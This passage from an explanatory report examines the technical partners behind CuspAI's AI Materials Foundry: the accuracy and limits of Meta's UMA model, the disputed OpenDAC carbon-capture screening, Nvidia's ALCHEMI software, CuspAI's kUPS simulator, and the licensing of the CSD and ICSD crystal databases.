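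The proportions depend on the elements present, the task, the charge and the spin. None of these change as the atoms move, so the program can add up the matrices once, before the simulation starts, and then run a much smaller model. UMA-M has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million at each step. Language models with experts can't add up their matrices in advance, because they usually use different experts for each word.

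Wood and colleagues found that going from one expert to eight improved the model a lot, going to 32 helped less, and going to 128 hardly helped. Experts made little difference in a much larger model, so UMA-L doesn't have any.

In March 2026 Meta added a new small version, UMA-S-1.2. On one Nvidia H100 chip it simulates 1,000 atoms at 24 steps per second, or about two billionths of a second of real motion per day of computing. That may be enough to watch a gas molecule move through a pore, but not to watch a material age. The older UMA-M runs at three steps per second but is still slightly better at picking out stable crystals and clearly better at finding how molecules bind to catalysts. UMA-S-1.2 is better on crystal vibrations and on molecules at long range. A competing model, Orb-v3, was faster in Meta's own comparison, at 30 steps per second.

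### Training data and accuracy

The original training set had 459 million structures, half of them from research on catalysts. The table compares the errors of UMA-M-1.1, an updated medium version, with the accuracy that Wood and colleagues suggest as a rough guide to practical usefulness. Errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). The **adsorption energy** is the change in energy when a molecule sticks to a surface or the inside of a pore.

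| Area | Structures in the original training set | Quantity tested | Average error (meV) | Suggested target (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic materials | 101 million | Energy per atom | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Molecules | 76 million | Energy per atom | 0.74 | 1–3 |
| Catalyst surfaces | 229 million | Adsorption energy | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecular crystals | 25 million | Energy per atom | 0.84 | 1–3 |
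| MOFs | 29 million | Adsorption energy | 294.1 | 100 |

UMA misses the target only for MOFs, the materials on which Meta and CuspAI have worked together. The test was hard, with frameworks and building blocks that were missing from the training data, but the error is still large. At low pressure, gas uptake depends exponentially on the adsorption energy, so a uniform error of 294 meV at room temperature would change the predicted uptake by a factor of more than 90,000. The three original sizes of UMA had nearly the same error on this test, so a larger model alone probably won't fix it.

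UMA does better at identifying stable crystals. On Matbench Discovery, the benchmark by Riebesell and colleagues, about 93% of the crystals that UMA-M classified as stable were stable according to DFT. Meta had first trained the model further on data that matched the benchmark's version of DFT. Roughly 15% of the benchmark's crystals are stable, which implies that UMA-M wrongly classifies a little over 1% of the unstable ones as stable. In the invented example, MIRA's first filter wrongly passed a similar share of bad candidates, which left a shortlist that was almost entirely bad.

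These tests all compare UMA with DFT, so they don't show how far either is from reality. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' predictions of the Henry coefficient with laboratory measurements for a few well-known MOFs. The Henry coefficient is the amount of gas a material takes up per unit of pressure when the pressure is very low. The table converts the models' average errors into approximate factors at room temperature, so 2 means that a prediction is typically twice or half the measured value.

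| Model | Carbon dioxide | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| UFF, a set of simple formulas from 1992 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| UMA-S-1.1 | 2.9 | 12 |
| UMA-M-1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| eSEN, trained on MOF data that included nitrogen | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Typical spread between laboratories | 1.9 | 1.4 |

For carbon dioxide, UMA-M's predictions differ from the measurements about as much as different laboratories' measurements differ from one another. For nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, the formulas from 1992 are more accurate than both versions of UMA. UMA's MOF training data included only carbon dioxide and water, and the eSEN result suggests that suitable training data would fix much of this weakness. Staff from Meta and CuspAI co-wrote the paper, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

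### Other known weaknesses

Meta also reported most of the other weaknesses described here. Developers don't always look hard for their own models' worst failures, so outside testers may well find more.

UMA's small and medium versions directly connect only atoms within 6 ångströms of each other, about four times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Information can travel further by passing from neighbour to neighbour, but not across a wider empty gap. In an example from Wood and colleagues, a molecule 7 ångströms above a catalyst has no effect on it in the model, although real electrical forces reach much further. On a test of molecules at long range, the small model's error fell from 195 meV in version 1.1 to 32 meV in version 1.2. The new version handles charge differently, but Meta also changed the training data and procedure, so it's hard to say which change helped most.

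**Charge and spin.** UMA treats each value of charge or spin as a separate label, which makes it hard for the model to generalise to values missing from the training data. Early versions had an average error of more than 500 meV in the energy difference between two spin states of a molecule. Only the molecular dataset varies charge and spin, so users can't specify how the magnetic atoms in a crystal line up. This could be a serious limitation for anyone designing magnets.

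Pulling two atoms apart is a standard test for this kind of model, and early versions of UMA sometimes gave wildly fluctuating energies. Version 1.2 gives smooth energy curves, and extra training data on pairs of atoms cut the average error for the molecular task from 2,430 meV to 61 meV. But when the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule are more than about 5.5 ångströms apart, UMA still wrongly gives each atom the spin of the whole molecule, in which every electron is paired. A nitrogen atom has seven electrons, so at least one must be unpaired.

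### OpenDAC and the 135 promising materials

Before CuspAI existed, Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology set out to calculate how thousands of MOFs bind carbon dioxide and water. Air is only about 0.04% carbon dioxide and usually contains far more water vapour, so a material for **direct air capture** has to bind carbon dioxide strongly and in preference to water. It also has to release the carbon dioxide again without too much heat.

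*The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents 39 million DFT calculations on 8,412 MOFs, which took more than 400 million hours of processor time. The researchers started from a database of MOFs that chemists had already made and kept those with pores wide enough for carbon dioxide and fewer than 1,000 atoms in the repeating box. They also created defective copies of many by removing some of the organic molecules that link the metal atoms.

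They calculated adsorption energies as

*E*(adsorption) = *E*(MOF with gas) − *E*(empty MOF) − *E*(gas)

A negative adsorption energy means that the gas binds. The researchers called a MOF promising if its adsorption energy for carbon dioxide was below −0.5 eV and lower than its adsorption energy for water. Of 5,079 MOFs without added defects, 135 qualified. An earlier search with simple formulas had found none, which they took as a sign that the formulas weren't accurate enough.

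Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on "The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery"*, repeated the search with nearly the same criteria and found one promising MOF, which wasn't among the 135. They attributed the difference to two errors.

The first problem was in the structures. MOFChecker, a program that looks for chemical mistakes, flagged about 40% of the underlying MOFs as having a net electric charge. The real materials are neutral, but the database entries lacked hydrogen atoms or had lost charged molecules when someone removed the solvent. DFT can still calculate an energy for such a structure, but it won't be the energy of the real material.

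The second error was in the energy of the empty MOF. A DFT program shifts the atoms until the energy stops falling, but it can stop at an arrangement that doesn't have the lowest energy. Adding a gas molecule can then move the framework into a lower-energy arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gas binds by 0.25 eV and the framework gains 0.30 eV by rearranging. The formula gives −0.55 eV, so a mediocre MOF passes the test. Jin and colleagues took the gas out again, let the empty framework settle, and used the lowest energy they found.

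Their search was narrower than the original because they left out the flagged structures, MOFs with 500 or more atoms in the repeating box, and MOFs with unpaired electrons. They therefore didn't recalculate every MOF on the list. The Financial Times' *Meta's AI climate tool raised false hope of CO₂ removal, scientists say* reported the critics' view that none of the 135 bound carbon dioxide strongly and that some didn't exist. For the flagged MOFs, the published critique mainly shows that the calculations described the wrong material. It doesn't establish how well the real one works.

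Berend Smit told the newspaper that he wished Meta's team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". Meta replied that it had only called the materials promising and worth a closer look. Andrew Medford of Georgia Tech said the aim had never been "to conclusively identify new materials". This defense is partly fair, since the 2023 paper did warn about both problems. But its abstract also promoted "a large number of MOFs with promising properties", so readers had good reason to take the list seriously. The earlier search that found nothing now looks closer to the truth.

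Another team has since found the same kind of problem with faulty structures. *LitMOF* (2025) screened MOFs for air capture before and after correcting their structures. On one measure of binding strength, the uncorrected structures produced 1,945 candidates, substantially more than the corrected ones. Even accurate binding energies may not be enough. Gu and Li (2026) argue in *Humid-air competitive adsorption invalidates conventional sorbent screening criteria for direct air capture* that the usual measures miss how water competes with carbon dioxide over a full cycle of capture and release.

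### What changed in 2025, and CuspAI's part

OpenDAC's 2025 release contains nearly 60 million calculations on about 15,000 MOFs, and adds nitrogen and oxygen. Sriram and colleagues used essentially the same fix for the empty frameworks as Jin and colleagues. Typical adsorption energies became weaker by more than 0.1 eV, and the team told users to discard the 2023 values. They also corrected a numerical shortcut that had caused errors of more than 0.2 eV in about 7% of a sample of the older calculations. The paper doesn't offer a new list of promising MOFs.

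They were less convinced by the criticism of the structures. They argued that the value of such checks is unclear and kept the flagged MOFs, but also released a filtered dataset without them. Their own results partly support the critics. The eSEN model trained on the filtered data predicted both Henry coefficients better than the one trained on all the data, and did much better on a separate test with flexible MOFs. UMA avoids the second error more easily than the 2023 models did, because it learns total energies and the user subtracts the empty framework's energy afterwards.

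Five of the paper's authors were at CuspAI, including Welling. They contributed new MOFs, helped generate examples of gas molecules in unfavourable positions, and led the comparison with measured Henry coefficients. One of them, Elias Moubarak, had co-written MOFChecker with Jin and Smit.

The paper gives a rare look at one of CuspAI's generative models. The model specifies the overall shape of the framework, then the metal clusters, then the organic molecules that join them, and another program assembles the pieces. MatterGen, by contrast, moves individual atoms. CuspAI generated 53,000 MOFs this way, and about 4,000 passed checks for collapse, overlapping atoms, unsuitable pores and other problems. The team kept the 460 that added the most variety. This was a sensible way to choose training data, but it doesn't show that the model can design a good material for air capture, and CuspAI's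 search with Meta produced nothing better than existing products.

### What Meta's membership adds

Anyone can request UMA through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Applicants must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and agree to the FAIR Chemistry License, which includes an acceptable use policy. "Openly available with conditions" describes UMA more accurately than Meta's term, "open source", which normally means that people can use the software for any purpose. Outsiders can also build on UMA, and one model that started from UMA-S-1.2, anisolv, is available under the same licence.

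CuspAI therefore didn't need Meta in the Foundry to use UMA. In a statement on CuspAI's website, Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, described the two companies as "longstanding partners" and said Meta's open models would help more teams. He didn't promise staff, money, computing time or early access to new models. Meta's researchers may still help CuspAI informally, as they evidently did with OpenDAC, which could be very useful to a company adapting UMA to new materials.

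Meta might gain experimental data from the Foundry. It also works on air capture with Numat, a company that makes MOFs, and Matt Uyttendaele of FAIR said Numat's experimental findings could help researchers check and improve their predictions. The Foundry's laboratories could provide similar evidence about many more kinds of material, but neither CuspAI nor Meta has said whether Meta will see the results.

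## Nvidia: computing power and simulation software

Nvidia is to supply the chips on which the Foundry runs models such as UMA. The only detail on this in North American Clean Energy's copy of the launch announcement is that Nvidia "will provide the compute infrastructure". CuspAI's website lists Nvidia and Meta as "core partners", separately from the other members. In a statement there that gave no figures, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, said the Foundry brings Nvidia's infrastructure together with chemistry and materials expertise.

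Neither company has disclosed how many chips Nvidia will provide, what type they are, where they will be, or whether members other than CuspAI can use them directly. It is also unclear whether Nvidia is giving the computing power away, discounting it or selling it at the normal price, since "provide" could mean any of these. Nvidia owns shares in CuspAI, so if it is selling the computing power, some of its investment could come back as revenue. Its support may not be exclusive, since TNW's *A British AI lab signed up Nvidia, Meta and Samsung* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had joined similar coalitions before.

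A rough calculation shows how much the missing chip count matters. If each candidate has 1,000 atoms and needs 200 steps to settle into a stable arrangement, one chip would take about 96 days to screen a million candidates at 24 steps per second, the speed of UMA's small version on an Nvidia H100. In its announcement, CuspAI refers to screening billions. One billion would take one chip 264 years, or 1,000 chips about three months. Smaller crystals would take less time, but a few thousand chips would still allow much larger searches than a few dozen.

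### ALCHEMI and the gain from batching

Nvidia also contributes software. It announced ALCHEMI, short for AI Lab for Chemistry and Materials Innovation, in 2024. Despite the name, ALCHEMI is a set of programs, which Nvidia divides into three layers:

- **Toolkit-Ops**, the lowest layer, does calculations that nearly every atomic simulation needs, such as finding which atoms are close to each other.
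- **ALCHEMI Toolkit** has larger parts, such as routines that move the atoms, from which developers can build their own simulations.
- **NIM microservices** are finished programs for researchers who would rather not build anything. Nvidia released two in March 2026, one that finds stable arrangements of atoms and one that simulates their motion.

Finding each atom's neighbours by comparing every possible pair takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 atoms. Toolkit-Ops can instead divide the space into small boxes and compare only atoms in the same or adjacent boxes, so the work grows in proportion to the number of atoms. It also calculates two kinds of force that models like UMA can miss or underestimate at long range: the force between electric charges, and dispersion, a weak attraction between all atoms that standard DFT doesn't treat systematically. Nvidia warned in its December 2025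 introduction to Toolkit-Ops that the dispersion correction tends to overestimate the attraction somewhat because it considers atoms only in pairs.

All three layers rely on **batching**, which means running many simulations on one chip at once. A graphics chip (GPU) has thousands of small processors. They can share the work within one step of a simulation, but they can't start the next step until they have calculated the atoms' new positions. A crystal with 50 atoms provides too little work for all the processors, so most of the chip sits idle. With batching, the program puts the atoms of hundreds of crystals into one long list, labels each atom with the crystal it belongs to, and calculates the forces for all the crystals together, leaving out any forces between atoms with different labels.

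ALCHEMI also keeps the whole simulation on the GPU. In older software, the GPU often calculates the forces while an ordinary processor handles the rest, and passing data between them slows the simulation.

The speed-ups in this table are Nvidia's own figures. Most come from two 2026 Nvidia publications, *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* and *Building Custom Atomistic Simulation Workflows for Chemistry and Materials Science*. Orb is a family of interatomic potentials, VASP is a widely used DFT program, and Lila Sciences is an American company building automated laboratories.

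| Task | Speed-up according to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Orb models with Toolkit-Ops, large systems | about 1.7 times |
| Orb models with Toolkit-Ops, batches of smaller systems | about 33 times |
| Finding stable arrangements in batches | 100 times |
| Finding stable arrangements with several VASP runs on one GPU | 3 times |
| Screening of materials at Lila Sciences | 50 times |
| Calculating magnetic properties at Lila Sciences, with VASP | 30% |

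The two Orb figures fit the explanation above, because a large system already keeps the chip busy and so has much less to gain. The larger figures depend heavily on their baseline, a GPU that handles one small crystal at a time, which is slow. DFT gains far less than the fast models do, which matters for CuspAI if it uses DFT to recheck its shortlists.

Nvidia wrote of Lila's results that "the speedups compound", but speedups can compound only within the same calculation, not across successive stages. As a hypothetical example, if screening and the magnetic calculations had each taken ten days, screening would now take about five hours and the magnetic calculations just under eight days. The whole job would be about 2.5 times faster, even though screening alone would be about 50 times faster. If a laboratory then needed two months to make the samples, the project would shrink from 80 days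 to 68.

None of the figures is for CuspAI's software.

### What kUPS does

CuspAI's own simulation program, kUPS, sits between MIRA and the chips. It uses the forces from UMA to calculate where the atoms go next. Both UMA and kUPS deal with individual atoms, although SiliconANGLE's account of the launch described kUPS as working at the molecular level.

CuspAI released version 1.0 of the software in April 2026. *kUPS* (Gao, Köhler et al., 2026) describes version 1.0.8, from October. Welling and Moubarak are among the developers, and Moubarak also worked on the 2025 OpenDAC release. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including companies outside the Foundry, use, change and sell the software.

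The program offers three main kinds of simulation. **Molecular dynamics** follows the atoms' motion in tiny time steps. **Relaxation** moves the atoms towards lower energy until the force on each is nearly zero. **Monte Carlo** simulation makes random changes and accepts or rejects each according to its effect on the energy. It doesn't follow real motion, so it can place a gas molecule directly in a pore.

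CuspAI wrote kUPS in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. JAX can calculate derivatives automatically, so a developer who writes a formula for the energy doesn't have to derive the forces by hand. It also translates a whole simulation into instructions for a particular type of chip, so the same kUPS code can run on ordinary processors, GPUs or Google's TPU chips, whereas ALCHEMI needs Nvidia hardware. This makes CuspAI somewhat less dependent on Nvidia, its main supplier, though its instructions for installing kUPS on GPUs cover only Nvidia's CUDA platform. AMD, Nvidia's rival and a fellow member of the Foundry, has not said whether it will provide chips.

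Meta wrote UMA for PyTorch, the main alternative to JAX, so CuspAI translates it into JAX with a converter called Tojax. According to CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations*, the translation leaves the model's structure and learned numbers unchanged. Meta's licence still applies, and users have to request access from both Meta and CuspAI. They can then run UMA in the ready-made programs for molecular dynamics and relaxation.

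The ready-made program for adsorption, the one that matters most for capturing carbon dioxide, doesn't use UMA. It combines the forces between electric charges with the Lennard-Jones formula, which dates from the early twentieth century:

*U*(*r*) = 4*ε*[(*σ*/*r*)¹² − (*σ*/*r*)⁶]

Here *U* is the energy of two atoms at distance *r*, *ε* sets the strength of their attraction and *σ* their size. The first term keeps the atoms from overlapping and the second pulls them together. A computer can evaluate the formula extremely quickly, but it can't describe a chemical bond forming between the gas and the crystal. The program also treats each gas molecule as rigid and never moves the framework, so the pores can't flex to make room.

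CuspAI has kept the random moves, the rule for accepting them and the energy model separate, so a programmer should be able to put UMA into an adsorption simulation. CuspAI may already do so privately.

### How far the integration with ALCHEMI has got

CuspAI said in July 2026 that it had built kUPS "in collaboration with" Nvidia's ALCHEMI team and that kUPS "is integrating with ALCHEMI", which implies that the integration was unfinished. The work was awkward at first because Nvidia wrote the first public version of Toolkit-Ops, released in December 2025, for PyTorch, and support for JAX came later.

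Nvidia has since removed most of that obstacle. Its *Change Log* records that version 0.3.0 of Toolkit-Ops made PyTorch optional and moved the core calculations into code that depends on neither PyTorch nor JAX. Toolkit-Ops now connects to both libraries, though it is still a public test version whose interface may change. Nvidia's *nvalchemiops.jax.neighbors* documents a function for finding neighbours that kUPS could call directly. The middle layer, ALCHEMI Toolkit, was still built around PyTorch when Nvidia introduced it in April 2026, and its ready-made connections were to the potentials MACE, TensorNet and AIMNet2, not to UMA.

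There is little public evidence that CuspAI has adopted the new connections. The October description of kUPS doesn't mention ALCHEMI, and CuspAI's tutorial on finding neighbours uses kUPS's own routines. TorchSim, an open-source simulation program written for PyTorch, already calls Nvidia's routines in *Source code for torch_sim.neighbors.alchemiops*. Nvidia named TorchSim as an early partner, and its December and April posts list five such partners in total, but not CuspAI. The integration may exist in CuspAI's private code, but on the public evidence it was incomplete in October 2026.

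It would probably help some simulations more than others. In molecular dynamics, every atom moves at every step, so the program has to keep its list of neighbours up to date for the whole crystal. A Monte Carlo move usually changes only one molecule. CuspAI's *Monte Carlo Moves* describes a routine that needs less computation because it updates only the affected neighbours, so a faster way to rebuild the whole list would help less there. kUPS also does its own batching. One command advances every simulation in a batch by one step, and each simulation accepts or rejects its own move.

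### Whether a carbon dioxide molecule enters the crystal

A Foundry member might want a porous crystal that takes carbon dioxide out of air. The simulation must calculate how many molecules the crystal holds when the surrounding gas is at a fixed temperature and pressure. At each step, kUPS picks one kind of move. It may shift a molecule, rotate it, or remove it and reinsert it elsewhere. It may also add or remove a molecule, with equal probability, which changes how much gas the crystal holds.

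To add a molecule, the program picks a random position and orientation and calculates the change in energy. It then accepts the insertion with probability

*P* = min[1, (*βfV*/(*N* + 1)) · exp(−*β*Δ*U*)]

where

- *β* is 1/(*k*T), with *k* Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature;
- *f* is the fugacity, a pressure corrected for the attraction and repulsion between gas molecules, which at low pressure is almost the same as the ordinary pressure;
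- *V* is the volume of the simulated box;
- *N* is the number of carbon dioxide molecules already in the box; and
- Δ*U* is the change in energy when the new molecule goes in, which is negative if the crystal attracts it.

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the insertion if the number is below *P*. CuspAI's *kups.mcmc.probability* gives an equivalent rule in logarithms.

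At 298 K (25°C) and 40 pascals, about the pressure of carbon dioxide in air, *βfV* is 0.00026 for an empty crystal (*N* = 0) in a cube 30 ångströms wide. This is the average number of carbon dioxide molecules in an equal volume of the air outside, or about one molecule for every 3,800 cubes. If the crystal didn't attract the gas at all, the simulation would accept only about one insertion in 3,800, so the chance of acceptance depends almost entirely on the exponential.

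At this temperature 1/*β* is 2.48 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol). If the molecule binds with an energy of −15 kJ/mol, the exponential is about 426 and *P* is about 0.11. At −40 kJ/mol the exponential is about ten million and the product is about 2,700, so the program always accepts. It does so at any energy below about −20.4 kJ/mol.

The table adds the chance that the program then accepts a proposal to remove the molecule, which follows from the same rule in reverse.

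| Binding energy (kJ/mol) | *βfV* · exp(−*β*Δ*U*) | Chance of accepting insertion | Chance of accepting removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00026 | 0.026% | 100% |
| −15 | 0.11 | 11% | 100% |
| −20 | 0.84 | 84% | 100% |
| −35 | 358 | 100% | 0.28% |
| −40 | 2,700 | 100% | 0.037% |

An error of 5 kJ/mol changes the value in the second column by a factor of about 7.5. If the true binding energy is −15 kJ/mol and the model predicts −20, the predicted chance of insertion is 84% instead of 11%, and a poor material looks much better than it is. Between −35 and −40, the same error doesn't affect the predicted chance of insertion, which is certain either way, but it changes how readily the molecule is predicted to leave. Even an error of 100 meV (9.6 kJ/mol), the suggested target for UMA's adsorption energies, would change the value in the second column by a factor of almost fifty.

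These probabilities apply only when the random position is a good one. In a real crystal, most random positions overlap an atom of the framework, which raises the energy so much that the program almost always rejects them. It may therefore need millions of attempts to measure the uptake reliably, and Nvidia's chips and batching help with this. Taking a hundred times as many independent samples makes the random error ten times smaller, but it doesn't correct an error in the force model, which would still make the uptake wrong on a faster computer.

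Speed is more valuable when CuspAI uses it to run a better force model. UMA's medium version, for example, predicts carbon dioxide uptake better than the simple formulas from 1992 but takes far more computing to run. If each attempted move took as long as a step of molecular dynamics, even the small version would need nearly 12 hours on one chip to attempt a million moves in a 1,000-atom crystal. At that rate, screening 10,000 such crystals would take one chip more than 13 years, or 1,000 chips about five days.

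## The databases and journals that supply the training data

CuspAI trains its generative models on data about crystals that chemists have already made, supplied by three partners. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a British charity, maintains the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) of organic and metal-organic crystals. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit company, maintains the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). Wiley, an American publisher, provides journal articles. CuspAI says it has exclusive rights to train AI on the CSD and the ICSD. If those rights are as broad as they sound, they would give it a considerable advantage over its rivals.

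### What an entry records and who checks it

An entry describes how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. To find this out, a crystallographer usually sends X-rays through the crystal, measures the pattern they form, and adjusts a model of the crystal until its predicted pattern matches. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is the **R factor**:

*R* = Σ |*F*(measured) − *F*(model)| / Σ *F*(measured)

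Here *F* is the amplitude of one scattered beam, and the sums run over all the beams. A perfect match gives zero, and a good structure of a small molecule often scores below 0.05. A structure with a low R factor can still contain mistakes. For example, hydrogen atoms scatter X-rays so weakly that leaving out a few hardly changes the R factor.

The finished entry gives the size and shape of the repeating box, its symmetry, and the element and position of each atom. If atoms of two elements share a position at random, the entry can record that too. It also cites the paper that reported the structure.

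Most chemistry journals require researchers to deposit new crystal structures. According to CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use*, CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe hold each deposit until publication, then add organic and metal-organic structures to the CSD and inorganic ones to the ICSD. RCSB PDB's *Education Corner* reports that over half a million people from more than 110 countries have contributed to the CSD.

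CCDC gives the size of the CSD as over 1.4 million structures. The ICSD is much smaller, with somewhat more than 300,000.

Johnson, Bruno and colleagues at CCDC write in *Duplicate Dilemma* (February 2026) that an expert curator handles every CSD entry. CCDC also checks for possible misconduct before each release. Vitaliy Kurlin, an outside researcher, found five pairs of entries in which different compounds had exactly the same atomic coordinates, which is almost impossible by chance. After CCDC and the journals investigated, three structures were corrected or retracted, and CCDC added warnings to the other cases. When a journal retracts a paper, CCDC deletes the coordinates, but the deletion doesn't change a model already trained on them.

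### Why a good record can be bad training data

CCDC wants the CSD to record every published structure, including repeated measurements of the same compound. The CSD has over 90 entries for ROY, a compound famous for crystallising in many forms. Kurlin counted 8,343 near-duplicates in the CSD, or 0.62% of the total. Johnson and colleagues replied that most are probably a normal result of repeating experiments. Saulius Gražulis, who maintains the rival Crystallography Open Database, similarly calls a structure published twice "a historical fact, which we preserve."

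About 5% of the compounds in the CSD have more than one entry. Keeping them all is reasonable for an archive, but it can mislead a developer. If one measurement of a compound goes into the training data and another into the test data, the model will seem better at predicting unfamiliar crystals than it is. Developers can avoid this by putting all the entries for a compound in the same set, or by using CCDC's lists of the best structure for each compound.

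The ICSD has a different weakness. *A century of structures* (Gross and Reeves-McLaren, 2026) checked 464 of the ICSD's oldest entries, from 1913 to 1929. One test estimates the strength of each bond from its length and adds up the strengths around each atom, which should roughly equal the atom's valence. In table salt, a sodium atom has a valence of 1 and six chlorine neighbours, so each bond should have a strength of about one sixth. The **global instability index** is the root-mean-square difference between these totals and the expected valences, and a value above about 0.2 usually suggests a problem. In 1913 the Braggs, the father and son who founded X-ray crystallography, reported a structure for salt that scores 0.005. The median for entries from before 1925 is 0.077.

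But a few entries are badly wrong. One gives beryllium oxide the structure of table salt, with six neighbours around each atom, although each atom has only four. An entry for tin telluride has roughly the opposite error. The ICSD records the corrections in a comments field, which an automated search for training data would probably miss. Gross and Reeves-McLaren proposed six machine-readable warnings and noted that the CSD already has quality labels of this kind.

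A few errors from the 1920s won't ruin a model trained on hundreds of thousands of crystals. The faulty metal-organic frameworks in OpenDAC are more worrying because they were far more common and also came from experiments. Even an accurate copy of a published structure may need a lot of work before anyone can simulate it.

### What the databases leave out

Crystal databases contain little information about what a material can do. CCDC lists 182,103 melting points in the CSD, enough for about 13% of the entries, and 30,275 records of biological activity, enough for about 2%. The CSD also has colours for more than a million crystals, but CCDC's list of additional data doesn't include band gaps, gas uptake or manufacturing cost. A company that wants a semiconductor with a band gap of 3.0 eV could use the ICSD to see which crystals exist, but would need another source for most of their band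 gaps.

Failed syntheses are missing too, because a chemist who didn't get a crystal has no structure to deposit. This can bias a model's predictions of what is easy to make. In an invented example, chemists attempt 1,000 compounds of type A and make 100, and attempt 50 of type B and make 40. The database then holds 100 compounds of type A and 40 of type B, so a model trained on it will propose type A more often, even though type B has a success rate of 80% and type A only 10%. The Foundry's laboratories could give CuspAI records of failed attempts, if members agree to share them.

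Journal articles fill some of these gaps. They often give the ingredients, the furnace temperature and the measured properties, but software has to extract these details from text, tables and graphs. They also report far more successes than failures. CuspAI hasn't said which Wiley journals it can use.

### The claim to exclusive rights

CuspAI says in its launch announcement, reproduced by North American Clean Energy, that it has "secured exclusive AI training rights" to datasets including the CSD and the ICSD. It claims only "licensed access" to content from Wiley and other publishers, so Wiley can presumably sell the same access to CuspAI's competitors. Licensed access doesn't necessarily include training, but Armughan Rafat of Wiley said on CuspAI's website that the publisher's literature would be "a foundational layer" for breakthroughs, which suggests that CuspAI can do more than read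 it.

Neither database provider has publicly repeated the word "exclusive". FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026), published the day after the launch, calls the ICSD "one of the scientific data sources" for the Foundry. It doesn't mention exclusivity, price or duration. The statements on CuspAI's website from Suzanna Ward, CCDC's executive director, and Andreas Schwartz of the ICSD don't mention them either. The trade press did not independently confirm the claim of exclusivity, and SCI's *CuspAI's ‘AI Materials Foundry’ aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck* attributes it to CuspAI.

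This silence is only weak evidence against the claim. CuspAI benefits from telling investors that its rivals can't use the data, while CCDC, a non-profit that relies on researchers' goodwill, has good reason not to publicise it. CCDC doesn't appear to have published anything about how long the rights last, what CuspAI paid or whether academics are exempt. Its standard terms make the details of each customer's order confidential, and its contract with CuspAI may well do the same.

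"Exclusive" could also mean several things. In English law, an exclusive copyright licence normally excludes everyone else, including the owner. CCDC probably hasn't agreed to that, because its *Licence Terms* refer to AI systems "made available by CCDC", so it evidently expects to offer some of its own. Under the terms, other customers can also ask for a separate AI licence. Drug companies are among the main users of the CSD, and CCDC would have had little reason to help a materials company by stopping them from training models of drug molecules. The most likely arrangement is exclusivity within a particular field, perhaps for a fixed number of years, which would be an important limit that CuspAI's description leaves out.

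### When CCDC changed its terms

CCDC used to let its ordinary customers train models. Its support page *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?*, last modified on 14 March 2025, said that a full paid licence covered "the training of algorithms and models". Customers had to ask before sharing a model outside their organisation.

CCDC's licence terms, as published online in August 2026, forbid customers to use its data to train or adjust an AI system, or to put the data into a searchable store for one, unless CCDC agrees otherwise in writing. The definition of an AI system covers any software that uses machine learning to generate, transform or classify content, so a student's small neural network for predicting melting points would count. Universities have no general exemption.

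The rules make a narrow exception for transient use. A chemist could give a few structures to a chatbot and ask what they have in common if the system deletes them after a reasonable time, only authorised users have access, and the provider has agreed not to train on them. Saving the structures in a form that the chatbot could search later would break the rules.

The terms are undated, but other documents narrow down when they changed. CCDC's *Conditions of Use*, still online in December 2025, had no clause on AI. The support page that allowed training was still up on 16 January 2026, so the change probably came between then and late August 2026, though CCDC could have changed its contracts earlier and been slow to update its website. Some customers may not have moved to the new rules, since CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreements* says that individual agreements may differ. Under the new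 terms, CCDC introduces changes at each renewal, usually once a year. If older contracts work the same way, some customers could keep their training rights into 2027.

CuspAI announced its exclusive rights during this period, and those rights would be worth little if every paying customer could train a model. But nothing published shows that CuspAI asked for the change or that CCDC made it for CuspAI's benefit. CCDC says it wants to prevent leaks and the "erosion" of its data's value. The detailed rules on prompting, retrieval and chatbot providers fit that explanation well, because they would do little to protect CuspAI from a rival but would help stop customers' data from ending up in somebody else's chatbot. Both motives may have played a part.

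The new terms leave the status of existing models unclear. A customer whose licence ends must delete CCDC's data within 14 days but may keep "derived data", which must not be traceable to the original or able to replace it. A model that predicts melting points would probably qualify as derived data, but a generative model that can reproduce thousands of CSD structures might not.

### Whether one company should have the rights

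One argument against exclusivity is that researchers, many of them publicly funded, grew the crystals, measured them and deposited the results without payment. The CSD's founders, J. D. Bernal and Olga Kennard, believed that using data collectively would lead to new knowledge, according to RCSB PDB. Someone who deposited a structure in 2015 could reasonably have expected other scientists to analyse it with any method, including ones not yet developed. If CuspAI's rights are broad, that depositor might now need permission to train a model on a database that contains their own work.

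*Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* (2026), a review published a month before the Foundry's launch, credits the open Protein Data Bank with helping to make possible AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A university group used the same data to build a competing system, RoseTTAFold, within months of seeing AlphaFold's results, which it could not have done if the data had been under an exclusive licence.

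CCDC reasonably answers that curation costs money. Subscriptions pay for its curators and for free services that let anyone deposit structures or look them up individually, though not download them in bulk. If a company could train a model on the whole CSD and sell access to it, some subscribers might cancel, and the curation that made the data valuable would lose its funding. A large payment from CuspAI could keep subscriptions affordable and the free services running.

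This is a good argument for charging AI companies, but a weaker one for licensing the data to only one of them. CCDC could sell the same training licence to ten companies, so exclusivity would bring in more only if CuspAI paid more than all the other likely buyers together. It might, because it benefits from keeping the data from competitors, but it would then be paying extra to make the data less useful to everyone else. Outsiders can't tell whether CCDC made a good bargain for science without knowing the price or the limits of the deal.

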